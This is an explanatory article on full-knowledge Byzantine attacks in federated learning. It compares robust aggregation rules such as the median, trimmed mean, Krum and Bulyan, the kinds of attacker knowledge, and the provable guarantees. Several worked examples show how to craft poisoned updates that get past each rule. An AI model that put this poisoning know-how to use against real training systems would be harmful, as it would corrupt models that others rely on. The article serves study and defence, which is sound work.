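# Full-knowledge attacks on federated learning and how they test robust aggregation

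## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train on their own records and send the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. Because the server never receives the records, it cannot check that a result came from real ones, so a malicious participant can send whatever it likes. Researchers have proposed many ways of combining the results that aim to limit the damage, and many attacks that get past them. In a full-knowledge attack, the attacker sees what every honest participant is about to send before deciding what to send itself.

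### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and set out the procedure that later work mostly follows. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph on them is useful for training language and image models, and much of it is private.

Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks a random fraction of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current global model, which is a list of d numbers called parameters (one of the small digit-recognition networks in the 2016 paper had 1,663,370). Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a vector of d numbers that describes how its data would change the model. The server combines the n updates it receives into one using a function called the aggregation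 rule, applies the result to the global model, and starts the next round.

An update can take two forms. In the simpler one, a client sends a gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and the server moves the model the opposite way. In Federated Averaging, which McMahan and colleagues recommend, a client saves communication by taking many such steps on its own before it sends the changed model. The difference matters little here because subtracting the same old model from every client's new one shifts all the vectors equally. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treat the two forms as equivalent for the aggregation rules they attack in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In the examples below, an update is the change a client proposes, so a positive number pushes a parameter up.

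Federated Averaging weights each client by how much data it holds. The robust rules below weight all clients equally, so "the mean" from here on is the unweighted average.

The data on one person's phone or in one hospital's records are not a representative sample of all clients' data. Two honest clients can therefore send quite different updates, so the server cannot treat an unusual update as proof that the client is malicious. The degree to which honest clients' data, and therefore their updates, differ is called heterogeneity.

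### Honest and Byzantine clients

An honest client follows the protocol and sends the update computed from its own data. A Byzantine client may send any vector and may coordinate with other Byzantine clients. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on unreliable computers. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware and software failures and corrupted local data as causes of Byzantine behavior, alongside deliberate attack. The cause makes no difference to a worst-case analysis. Researchers usually assume a single attacker who controls f of the n clients in a round. The attacker may choose the vectors directly (model poisoning) or corrupt the training data on its clients and then let them train normally (data poisoning).

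The attacks here are untargeted, meaning the attacker tries to make the finished model wrong as often as possible on all inputs, until nobody can use it. Fang and colleagues give the example of a company that sabotages a competitor's system. Backdoor attacks, which leave the model accurate on ordinary inputs and make it misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen, are a separate subject.

Every rule below assumes that Byzantine clients are a minority. If half the clients send one vector and the other half send another, the server cannot tell from the vectors which half is honest. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that no rule can be robust by their definition unless n > 2f.

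### Six aggregation rules and one example

In a simple example, a model has one parameter (d = 1) and seven clients, two of them Byzantine. The five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the honest average is 1.0 and the parameter should increase by about 1. Both Byzantine clients send −100.

**The mean.** The seven numbers add up to −195, so their mean is about −27.9. The parameter should rise by 1 but falls by almost 28. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single Byzantine client can corrupt any rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of the updates, so the mean tolerates f = 0. To set the mean to any value U, the client sends nU minus the sum of everyone else's updates. With one Byzantine client and our five honest ones, making the mean exactly −1 takes an update of −6 − 5 = −11. A client that doesn't know the honest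 sum cannot hit a chosen target, but it can still wreck the model by sending any enormous number.

The server could instead choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule works against one Byzantine client but fails against two. Suppose one of them sends −100 as a decoy and the other sends −15.8, which is the average of all seven updates, including its own. The average of a set of numbers has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks −15.8.

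To compute the **coordinate-wise median**, the server sorts the n values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed this rule together with the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. In the example, the sorted list is −100, −100, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and the median is 0.9. As long as n > 2f, the median lies within the range of the honest values. Making the false values more extreme doesn't help the attacker either, since −100 and −1,000,000 give the same median.

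To compute the **trimmed mean**, the server again works parameter by parameter. It drops a fixed number of the largest values and the same number of the smallest, then averages the rest. It must drop at least f at each end and have something left, which again requires n > 2f. Dropping two at each end in the example leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is 0.9. Any Byzantine value that survives the trimming has honest values on both sides, which limits the harm it can do. The server also still averages over several clients, whereas the median keeps only one or two. However, someone has to guess f in advance. If the guess is too low, extreme values get through. Fang and colleagues found that trimming more than necessary raises the model's error when nobody is attacking.

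**Krum.** The median and trimmed mean look at one parameter at a time. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Its starting point is that the honest majority should form a cluster, so the server could look at every possible group of n − f updates and keep the tightest. With 100 clients and 20 Byzantine ones that would mean about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. Krum replaces the search with a score:

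score of client i = the sum of squared distances from its update to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it.

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Ties go to the client with the smaller identification number. Counting only the nearest updates prevents the decoy trick, because a remote vector no longer affects the other updates' scores. At most f − 1 of the neighbours in a Byzantine update's score are also Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 1 are honest, and the update can be selected only if it is close to honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for n > 2f + 2.

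In the example, each score covers three neighbours. Each −100 is at distance zero from the other, but its other two neighbours are honest values about 101 away, so its score exceeds 20,000. The honest values 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.14, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06. If the clients are numbered in increasing order of value, Krum returns 0.9.

Krum keeps one update and discards the rest, including good ones. **Multi-Krum** averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case m = 1. Blanchard and colleagues first described a slower version that runs Krum m times and removes the winner each time, while Bareilles and colleagues score the updates once and take the best m. With m = n − f = 5 in the example, the server averages the five honest values and gets exactly 1.0. Bareilles and colleagues cite several papers that use Multi-Krum instead of Krum, and experiments in which it is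 more robust and trains faster. They also change the score slightly by using the n − f nearest neighbours and counting the update itself as one of them. With that score, they prove Multi-Krum robust whenever n > 2f.

**Bulyan.** Distance-based rules have a weakness when models have many parameters. Suppose d is 1,000,000 and honest updates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate. Two honest updates are then about 141 apart, because the small differences across a million coordinates add up. Suppose a Byzantine client sends the honest average in every coordinate but one, and shifts that one by 100, which is a thousand standard deviations. Its update is also about 141 from an honest one, so distance alone can't distinguish it from the others. A server that selects it moves that one parameter much too far.

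*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced Bulyan, which combines both kinds of rule to close this gap. The server first runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. The shifted coordinate may survive the selection, but it is far from the median for its parameter, so the averaging step excludes it. Because Bulyan discards in two rounds, it needs many honest clients. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, or at least eleven clients when two are Byzantine, so it does not apply to the example. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, the server runs Krum 60 times and averages 20 values per parameter.

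| Rule | Condition | Largest f when n = 100 | Result with two −100s | Result with two +100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | f = 0 | 0 | −27.9 | 29.3 |
| Median | n > 2f | 49 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | n > 2f | 49 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 48 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 5 in the example) | n > 2f | 49 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 | needs 11 clients | needs 11 clients |

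These conditions are ceilings. They mark where a guarantee of some kind exists, and the guarantee can be weak near the ceiling.

### An attacker who does not know which way to push

The last column of the table shows that if the two Byzantine clients send +100 instead of −100, the median is 1.1. The parameter then moves in the direction the honest clients wanted, but slightly further, so the attack has helped unless the extra 0.1 overshoots. An attacker who doesn't know the signs of the honest updates has to guess the sign separately for each of the d parameters, and many of the guesses will push the model the right way.

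Fang and colleagues measured how much the direction of an attack matters. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and let the attacker see all the honest updates. In one version, the attacker moved each parameter as far as possible in whichever direction allowed the larger shift, regardless of where the honest clients were heading. The model misclassified 10% of test images with the trimmed mean and 12% with the median, compared with 12% and 13% without an attack, so the attack did no harm and perhaps helped slightly. In the other version, the attacker always pushed against the honest direction, and the errors rose to 52% and 29%. With Krum, the error was high in both versions, at 87% when the attacker ignored the honest direction and 80% when it pushed against it. This is likely because Krum applies a single update, so when the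 server selects a crafted one, no honest update contributes to that round's step.

The attacker's influence also depends on how much the honest clients disagree. In the example they nearly agree, so the worst the median can do is 0.9. Suppose they had sent −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, which also average 1. Two values of −100 from the attacker would then bring both the median and the trimmed mean to −1, moving the parameter the wrong way. Both rules are working as intended, since −1 is an honest client's value, but when honest updates are this scattered, a value that lies between them can still be a bad one.

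Suppose the attacker sees the original five numbers before it sends anything. Against the median, the only useful thing it learns is their sign. Any two numbers below 0.8 lower the median to 0.9, and nothing lowers it further. Against Krum, it learns much more. Krum would never select the blind −100, but if both Byzantine clients send 0.81, each has the other at distance zero and the honest 0.8 and 0.9 close by, for a score of 0.0082. The best honest score is 0.0102, so Krum returns 0.81, which is lower than every honest value except 0.8. To find that number, the attacker had to know the honest updates and how Krum would score them.

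A real model has millions of parameters instead of the example's one, and its honest clients' updates agree much less closely. What changes in that setting when the attacker sees the honest updates before sending its own?

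## What the attacker knows, and how it could find out

In a full-knowledge attack, the attacker reads the n − f honest updates of a round and then chooses the f updates that its own clients will send. Many papers call this attacker "omniscient". The assumption goes back to Krum, for which Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine clients know the other clients' vectors and the aggregation rule, and work together.

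In their formal definition of a robust rule, the honest updates V₁, V₂, … are drawn independently at random from one distribution. The Byzantine updates B₁, …, B_f may be any random vectors, "possibly dependent" on the honest ones. A blind attacker chooses its vectors without seeing the V's. A full-knowledge attacker can compute each B from all the V's with any formula, for example by averaging them and reversing the sign. A rule meets the definition only if it withstands every such attack.

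Each round therefore has a fixed order. The server broadcasts the model, the honest clients compute their updates, the attacker reads them, and only then do the Byzantine clients send theirs. Going last doesn't hurt the attacker as long as it meets the server's deadline (Blanchard and colleagues have the server count a missing update as a vector of zeros). It helps a great deal if the attacker also knows the aggregation rule. Blanchard and colleagues' server applies a deterministic function, so the attacker can run the same function itself and test candidate updates one after another. Fang and colleagues attack Krum in this way. They start with a large deviation, run Krum on the honest updates plus the crafted ones, and halve the deviation until Krum selects a crafted one. An attacker could find the 0.81 that beat Krum in the seven-client example by a similar search.

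Because one attacker controls all f Byzantine clients, it also knows which clients are honest, which no honest client knows (*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, 2020). The same paper calls the attacker "omniscient but not omnipotent" because the attacker cannot alter honest clients' messages. Papers differ on whether it can delay them. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* allows finite delays, while *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) allows none.

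### What there is to know

The adversary in the 2023 definition knows the data, the algorithm and all its parameters, for the server and every client, at all times. In practice, an attacker could know only some of this.

The attacker might have the honest clients' data instead of their updates. With the data and the current global model, it can compute the updates itself each round, without intercepting them. But clients usually train on a random batch of their data, so an attacker that doesn't know the batch can only predict the update. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) assumes an attacker that has the data, predicts the honest gradients, and keeps track of each client's momentum (a running average of its past gradients). The paper calls this attacker omniscient, although the attacker does not know the aggregation rule.

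Knowledge of the aggregation rule is separate, and often easier to get. Fang and colleagues point out that an operator may publish its rule to earn users' trust. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can guess one, design an attack against it, and hope the attack also works against the actual rule.

An attacker that controls clients can get past global models with little effort, because the server has to send the model to every client that trains on it. When the clients are phones, the server picks only a few per round, so an attacker with few devices will often have only an older model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls this "stale whitebox" access. It also distinguishes Byzantine clients that coordinate within a round from those that coordinate across rounds, and suggests that coordination across rounds may be the worse problem for designing defences.

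The last item is the server's random choices, such as which clients it will pick next. If a server computed Krum's distances on a random subset of the parameters, an attacker who knew the rule and every honest update still couldn't be sure of the outcome. Even the 2023 definition doesn't clearly cover this case, since a random number the server hasn't drawn yet is not part of its present state.

### How papers sort attackers

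Fang and colleagues make the distinction that most later work uses. An attacker with full knowledge knows the training data and local model of every client, while one with partial knowledge knows only those of the f clients it controls. In either case, the attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule. They concede that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice, since the data are spread over many devices, and use it to estimate the most harm their attacks could do. They also favor the defender by assuming that the server knows f exactly and sets its rule accordingly.

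*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) defines four attackers by combining the possible answers to the two questions. In the attackers' names, "agr" stands for the aggregation rule.

| Attacker | Sees honest updates | Knows the rule | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | yes | yes | The strongest; shows how severe the threat can be and lets an operator test its own rule |
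| updates-only | yes | no | Sets an upper limit for attacks built without the rule |
| agr-only | no | yes | Computes honest updates on its own clients' data and works from those |
| agnostic | no | no | The weakest |

Full knowledge covers the agr-updates and updates-only settings, and Blanchard and colleagues' attacker has agr-updates knowledge. The word "agnostic" causes some confusion because, applied to an attack, it usually means only that the attack doesn't depend on the aggregation rule. An attacker who sees every honest update can therefore run an "agnostic attack".

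Papers on defences differ in the attacker they assume. *ProDiGy* (2025) assumes that malicious clients know the aggregation rule and the honest updates and can collude, and calls this the strongest adversarial model. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the attacker observes every message between the server and the honest clients. *FLAegis* (2025) lets malicious clients see each other's updates but not honest ones. This attacker is easier to defend against than the other two, even if f and n are the same.

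Model poisoning is one of three things that can be mistaken for full knowledge. It concerns what the attacker can send. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between model and data poisoning with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. A data poisoner can never produce a gradient of 5 there, however much it corrupts its clients' records, but a model poisoner can send 5 directly. Seeing every honest update would not remove the data poisoner's limit.

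An attacker who knows only the aggregation rule still lacks full knowledge. If the server uses Krum, for example, the attacker knows that its update must lie close to a cluster, but it doesn't know where the cluster is.

An attacker that controls more clients also knows more, because it can have each of them train honestly, look at the resulting updates, and then send something else. If all clients hold similar data, the unsent updates are a random sample of what the honest clients are sending. For a parameter whose honest values have standard deviation σ, the average of two such updates typically differs from the true average by about 0.7σ, and the average of 20 by about 0.2σ. An experiment that compares full with partial knowledge therefore has to hold f fixed.

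### A hard case

Papers disagree about whether *A Little Is Enough*, one of the most widely used attacks, needs full knowledge. In this attack, the Byzantine clients shift each parameter a small number of standard deviations away from the honest average. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) presented it as the first "non-omniscient" attack on distributed learning. Their algorithm estimates the average and standard deviation using only the corrupted clients' own updates. This works if all clients' data come from the same distribution and the attacker controls a representative share of the clients.

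Later papers describe the attack quite differently. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that it assumes complete knowledge of the honest clients' gradients. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* cites it as a precedent for its own omniscient attacker, and *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes it as using the honest clients' statistics for each parameter.

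The attacker uses the same formula in every case, but with different inputs. In the seven-client example, the honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Suppose the two Byzantine clients would have sent 1.1 and 1.3 if they had trained honestly on their own data. An attacker aiming for one standard deviation below the honest average sends 0.86 if it knows the honest updates. If it has only its own two, it estimates an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and sends 1.1. That is above the honest average, so under plain averaging it pushes the parameter further in the direction of the honest updates.

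The name *A Little Is Enough* therefore covers both a full-knowledge attack, in which the attacker uses the honest clients' statistics but doesn't need to know the aggregation rule, and a partial-knowledge attack that uses the statistics of the attacker's own clients. Comparing two papers' results for it requires checking which clients' updates each paper averaged.

### How an attacker could see honest updates

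The most direct way to learn the other clients' updates is to intercept them. Baruch and colleagues mention an attacker who controls only the traffic between clients and server. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, develops the idea for wireless networks. The attacker is a legitimate participant with a radio receiver near the other devices. It overhears the models they upload, learns how those models correlate with one another, and builds a malicious model that preserves the correlations while raising the training loss. It needs no training data. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on the user devices fell below 50%.

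Encryption is the obvious obstacle. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, assume that clients and server communicate over the same kind of secure channel that protects web traffic. Li and colleagues reply that cryptography prevents eavesdropping only "to some extent" and cite work on deciphering encrypted messages. That is a weak answer for a well-run system, where the attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the implementation or gain access to the devices themselves.

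*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker who needs the honest updates also has to wait for the slowest honest client. Because rounds last a fixed time, the attacker risks missing the deadline for its own upload. It could send earlier by settling for most of the honest updates, but it would no longer have full knowledge.

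In decentralised learning, an attacker can see other users' models without intercepting anything, because there is no server and each user sends its model directly to its neighbours and averages what it receives. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) shows how a malicious neighbour can exploit this. Suppose a victim averages its own value, 0.8, with 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 from three honest neighbours and a value from the attacker, all weighted equally. An attacker that knows these values can move the victim to 0 by sending −3.8, which makes the five numbers add up to 0. It can send other users different numbers, chosen to cancel the values they average.

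The researchers tried this on nine users, one of them Byzantine. Each honest user limited how far any neighbour could pull its model in one step, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. In a grid-like network, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 84–87% to 9.8%, about the same as guessing. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows every message on the network. A real peer sees only its own neighbours' models, so it would know this much only if it were also connected to the victim's neighbours.

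An ordinary federated client receives only the new global model, but it can use that to learn about the other clients' updates. Under the plain mean with equal weights, the change in the global model times the number of clients equals the sum of all the updates, so a client can subtract its own update to get the sum of the others. If the global model moved by 1.0 in a round with seven clients, and the attacker's two clients each sent 1.0, the five honest updates added up to 5. If there were only one honest client, the attacker would recover its exact update. Under Krum, the server applies a single client's update, so the change in the model equals that update.

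The attacker gets all of this information one round late. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that it still helps near the end of training, when updates are small and change little between rounds, so last round's sum is a good estimate of this round's. The method suits a small federation in which the same clients take part every time, but it works poorly with phones, because the server picks different devices in each round. It also reveals the average of the honest updates but not their spread, so an attacker could use it to choose a direction or to hit a target under the plain mean, but not to work out how close to the other updates Krum requires its own to be.

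An attacker with partial knowledge doesn't see the honest clients' updates, but it can estimate their distribution from the clients it controls. For the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues compute the average μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter over the attacker's f clients. To push a parameter up, the attacker sends values between μ + 3σ and μ + 4σ. If the values from 80 honest clients follow a bell curve with that average and spread, μ + 3σ exceeds all of them with probability 0.898, and μ + 4σ with probability 0.998. When honest clients hold very different data, the attacker's sample may give poor estimates of the average and spread.

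### What privacy protections hide, and from whom

Federated systems have a privacy reason to hide updates, since an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for each parameter. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose two clients hold 0.8 and 1.2 and their secret number is 5. They send 5.8 and −3.8, which don't reveal the updates individually but add up to the correct 2.0.

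With secure aggregation, an eavesdropper who breaks the channel's encryption sees only masked numbers. An attacker can still subtract its own updates from the change in the global model, or use its own clients to estimate the honest clients' updates, because neither method requires reading the honest clients' messages.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. In the seven-client example with two values of −100, the server would learn that the updates add up to −195 but not what each client sent. It could compute the mean, but not the median, which needs the individual values, or Krum, which needs the distances between individual updates. In 2020, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues called combining privacy for clients with security for the server an open problem.

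Operators have mostly not had to choose between secure aggregation and robust rules. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that four support secure aggregation and two list a robust rule such as Krum. They conclude that researchers should not assume that updates are hidden from the server. Their survey also weakens this conclusion somewhat, because three of the five platforms without secure aggregation support homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read.

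Under local differential privacy, each client adds random noise before it sends anything. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ that differ in one record and for any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y].

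With a small ε, nobody who sees the output can infer much about any single record. Only the client has its true update, and anyone who intercepts its message gets the noisy version.

For a poisoning attack, though, the noisy version matters, because the server aggregates the noisy updates. An attacker who has them all can predict the outcome of a known deterministic rule as well as if there were no noise. Wang and colleagues' strongest attacker can do this because it intercepts the noisy reports on their way to the server. The noise may even help the attacker, because when honest updates differ more, a false one can deviate further without standing out. But one of the protocols that Wang and colleagues attack restricts what the attacker can send, because clients report each parameter as one of only two permitted values and any other value would reveal the attacker.

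### Do such attackers exist?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that production systems rarely face the attackers that the literature assumes. They call access to all clients' data impractical and leave full knowledge out of their experiments. Most of their argument, however, concerns how many clients an attacker could control. Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed the attacker controlled 20–50% of the clients. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. A model poisoner has to break into each device or buy it, at about $25 apiece, and then keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. An insider at the app's maker might reach such a share, but would probably also control the server and so have no need for a poisoning attack.

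They put the realistic limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which is easier because the attacker only has to corrupt a device's data. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 devices, which would cost about $2.5 million at $25 each.

At these shares, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on three datasets when the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a simple cap on the length of each update. The main reason is that the server picks so few clients. For FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, it picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. A share of 0.01% is three or four compromised clients, which the server will pick two or three times in total during training. In nearly every round f is zero, so the attacker's knowledge makes no difference.

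The results for the plain mean are less clear. For model poisoning at 0.01% on FEMNIST, the paper's introduction reports a fall in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, while its results section reports a loss of about 2 points. The other two datasets had 1,000 and 5,000 clients, and 0.01% of either is less than one client. The paper also scores each run by its best accuracy in any round. A model that one malicious update ruins in round 400 can therefore still be scored on its accuracy in round 399, which is fair only if the operator notices the damage and goes back to the earlier model.

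Chen and colleagues reach a similar view from a different calculation. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of those picked are its own. In their experiments, several attacks that look strong in idealised settings became unstable or lost their effect under practical constraints.

The argument from numbers does not carry over to federations of hospitals or banks. These have at most about a hundred members, all of whom take part in every round, so a single attacker among ten hospitals makes up 10% of the federation. A member can also learn more about the others by subtracting its own update than it could in a larger federation. For these federations, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside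 a member's systems for a long time. That may well make attacks rare, but it doesn't rule out a member that decides to cheat, which has no need to break in.

Attack researchers have also replied to the point about cost, arguing that an attacker may not need to break into phones if it can register fake ones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes 20 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already answered that an operator who lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before deploying federated learning at all. The dispute therefore depends on how well operators verify that clients are real devices, which experiments on aggregation rules cannot settle.

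Other researchers have dropped the demanding assumptions about what the attacker knows. In *XFED* (2026), each compromised client uses only its own data, its own training code and the global models it has received. It doesn't know the aggregation rule, see other clients' updates or communicate with the other compromised clients. Such an attack avoids the objections about interception and deadlines, but it still needs enough compromised clients to have an effect.

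Researchers who assume full knowledge seldom defend it as realistic. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*, say in their attack paper that the agr-updates attacker has limited practical significance. They still use it, as Fang and colleagues do, to find out how much damage an attack could do.

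## Why guarantees are stated against a fully informed attacker

Researchers prove guarantees against a fully informed attacker, though they rarely expect to meet one, so that the same guarantees hold against weaker attackers. This follows because a Byzantine client may send any vector, and a fully informed attacker can ignore what it has seen and do whatever a less informed one can.

An attack can be modeled as a function that takes what the attacker sees and returns f vectors. An attacker who sees more can use more inputs, so a fully informed attacker can use every function available to a blind or partially informed one. Its worst attack therefore does at least as much damage as theirs. If no full-knowledge attack can move the aggregate more than a certain distance from the honest average, no other attack can either.

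A guarantee against a fully informed attacker extends to a less informed one only if the two are equal in everything except knowledge. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows the problem for statistical samples instead of federated rounds. Its oblivious adversary corrupts the source of the data before anyone draws a sample, so the number of corrupted points varies by chance. Its adaptive adversary sees the sample first but has a fixed quota. When the oblivious adversary happens to corrupt more points than the quota allows, the adaptive one can copy it only approximately. Federated learning has a similar gap when the server picks clients at random. A proof for f = 2 doesn't apply to a round in which the server happens to pick three Byzantine clients.

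This argument does not extend to experiments. One full-knowledge attack tests only one function from the set, so the damage it does is a lower bound on the worst case. Another function may do more damage, possibly one that a blind attacker could use. Krum withstands the two values of −100 but not the 0.81, so someone who tried only the first attack would have missed the one that beats it.

### One Byzantine client against any weighted sum

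Blanchard and colleagues need only one formula to prove their negative result about weighted sums. Let the rule compute λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with no weight equal to zero, and let U be any vector. If client n is Byzantine, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, only U remains, so a single client has chosen the result. The server could defend itself by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it knew which client to ignore.

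The proof is a full-knowledge attack because its formula contains every honest update. Several Byzantine clients can carry out the attack together. In the five-client example, the honest updates add up to 5. If two Byzantine clients send −6 each, the total is −7 and the mean of the seven updates is −1.

If the attacker knew only its own clients' honest updates, it would estimate the honest average at 1.2, as in the earlier example, and the honest sum at 6. It would send −6.5 twice, and the mean would be −1.14, close to the target of −1.

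### Two definitions of a robust rule

A positive result needs a definition of what a good rule achieves. In the definition by Blanchard and colleagues, which lets the Byzantine vectors depend on the honest ones, the expected honest update is the true gradient g. For an angle α between 0° and 90°, a rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if two things hold wherever the f Byzantine vectors sit in the list. The first is

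⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0,

where E F is the average output of the rule and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90° apart. On average, then, the aggregate still points broadly the same way as the true gradient. The second condition limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length in terms of the moments of an honest update, which rules out outputs that are usually fine and occasionally enormous.

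Krum meets this definition when n > 2f + 2 and

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖, with η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of an honest update in one parameter, so √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. This noise must be small compared with the gradient, and how small depends on η, which is about 36 for 100 clients with 20 Byzantine ones and about 7.3 for seven clients with two Byzantine ones. In the five-client example, σ is 0.14 and the average is 1.0. Since 7.3 × 0.14 is slightly more than 1, even these clients, which nearly agree, narrowly miss the theorem's condition.

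Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, since a batch k times as large divides σ by √k. But ‖g‖ shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails for any fixed batch size.

The condition has no term for what the attacker knows because the proof holds however the attacker uses the honest updates to choose its vectors. If Krum selects a Byzantine vector, that vector's score is no higher than any honest client's score. Each honest client counts n − f − 2 neighbours and leaves out f + 1 other clients, at least one of which must be honest. Any Byzantine vector among its neighbours is therefore at least as close as that honest one. So the distances between honest updates limit the honest client's score, which in turn limits how far the selected Byzantine vector can be from the honest ones.

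Much later work uses a definition without probabilities. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the group S),

where x̄ is the average of the group. If the group is the honest clients, the left side is the squared error of the aggregate and the right side is κ times the spread of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. Because it also has to hold for any vectors, it covers a fully informed attacker without mentioning one. However the attacker computes its updates, it ends up sending vectors.

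Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works for it. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose that five of seven clients send 0 and two send 1. If the five are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could also be the two that sent 1 and three of those that sent 0. The rule receives the same seven numbers in this case, so it still returns 0, but the honest clients' average is 0.4 and their spread is 0.24. The squared error is 0.16, so κ is at least 0.16/0.24 = 2/3, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 7 and f = 2.

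### How much honest clients may differ

The coefficient κ limits the error of one round relative to the spread of the honest updates. A result about a whole training run also needs a limit on that spread. Allouah and colleagues use a condition with two constants, G and B, which must hold for every possible model:

average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L‖² over the honest clients ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L‖².

Here Lᵢ is the loss on client i's data, L is the average loss of the honest clients, and ∇ is the gradient. G covers the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest clients, where ∇L is zero, and B covers the disagreement that grows with the size of ∇L.

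Earlier theory bounded the spread of honest gradients by a constant G², but Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for simple linear regression. Their example has two honest clients with one data point each, whose gradients are θ (the model parameter) and 0. The spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. The average gradient is θ/2, whose square is also θ²/4, so a bound of G² plus B² times the squared average gradient holds exactly with G = 0 and B = 1.

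Combining this condition with (f, κ)-robustness gives a simple bound, which Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use to treat the whole problem as gradient descent with a faulty gradient:

‖F − ∇L‖² ≤ κG² + κB² · ‖∇L‖².

If κB² reaches 1, the error can be as long as the gradient, and the server may make no progress. If κB² is below 1, training moves towards the minimum until the gradient is so short that the κG² term dominates.

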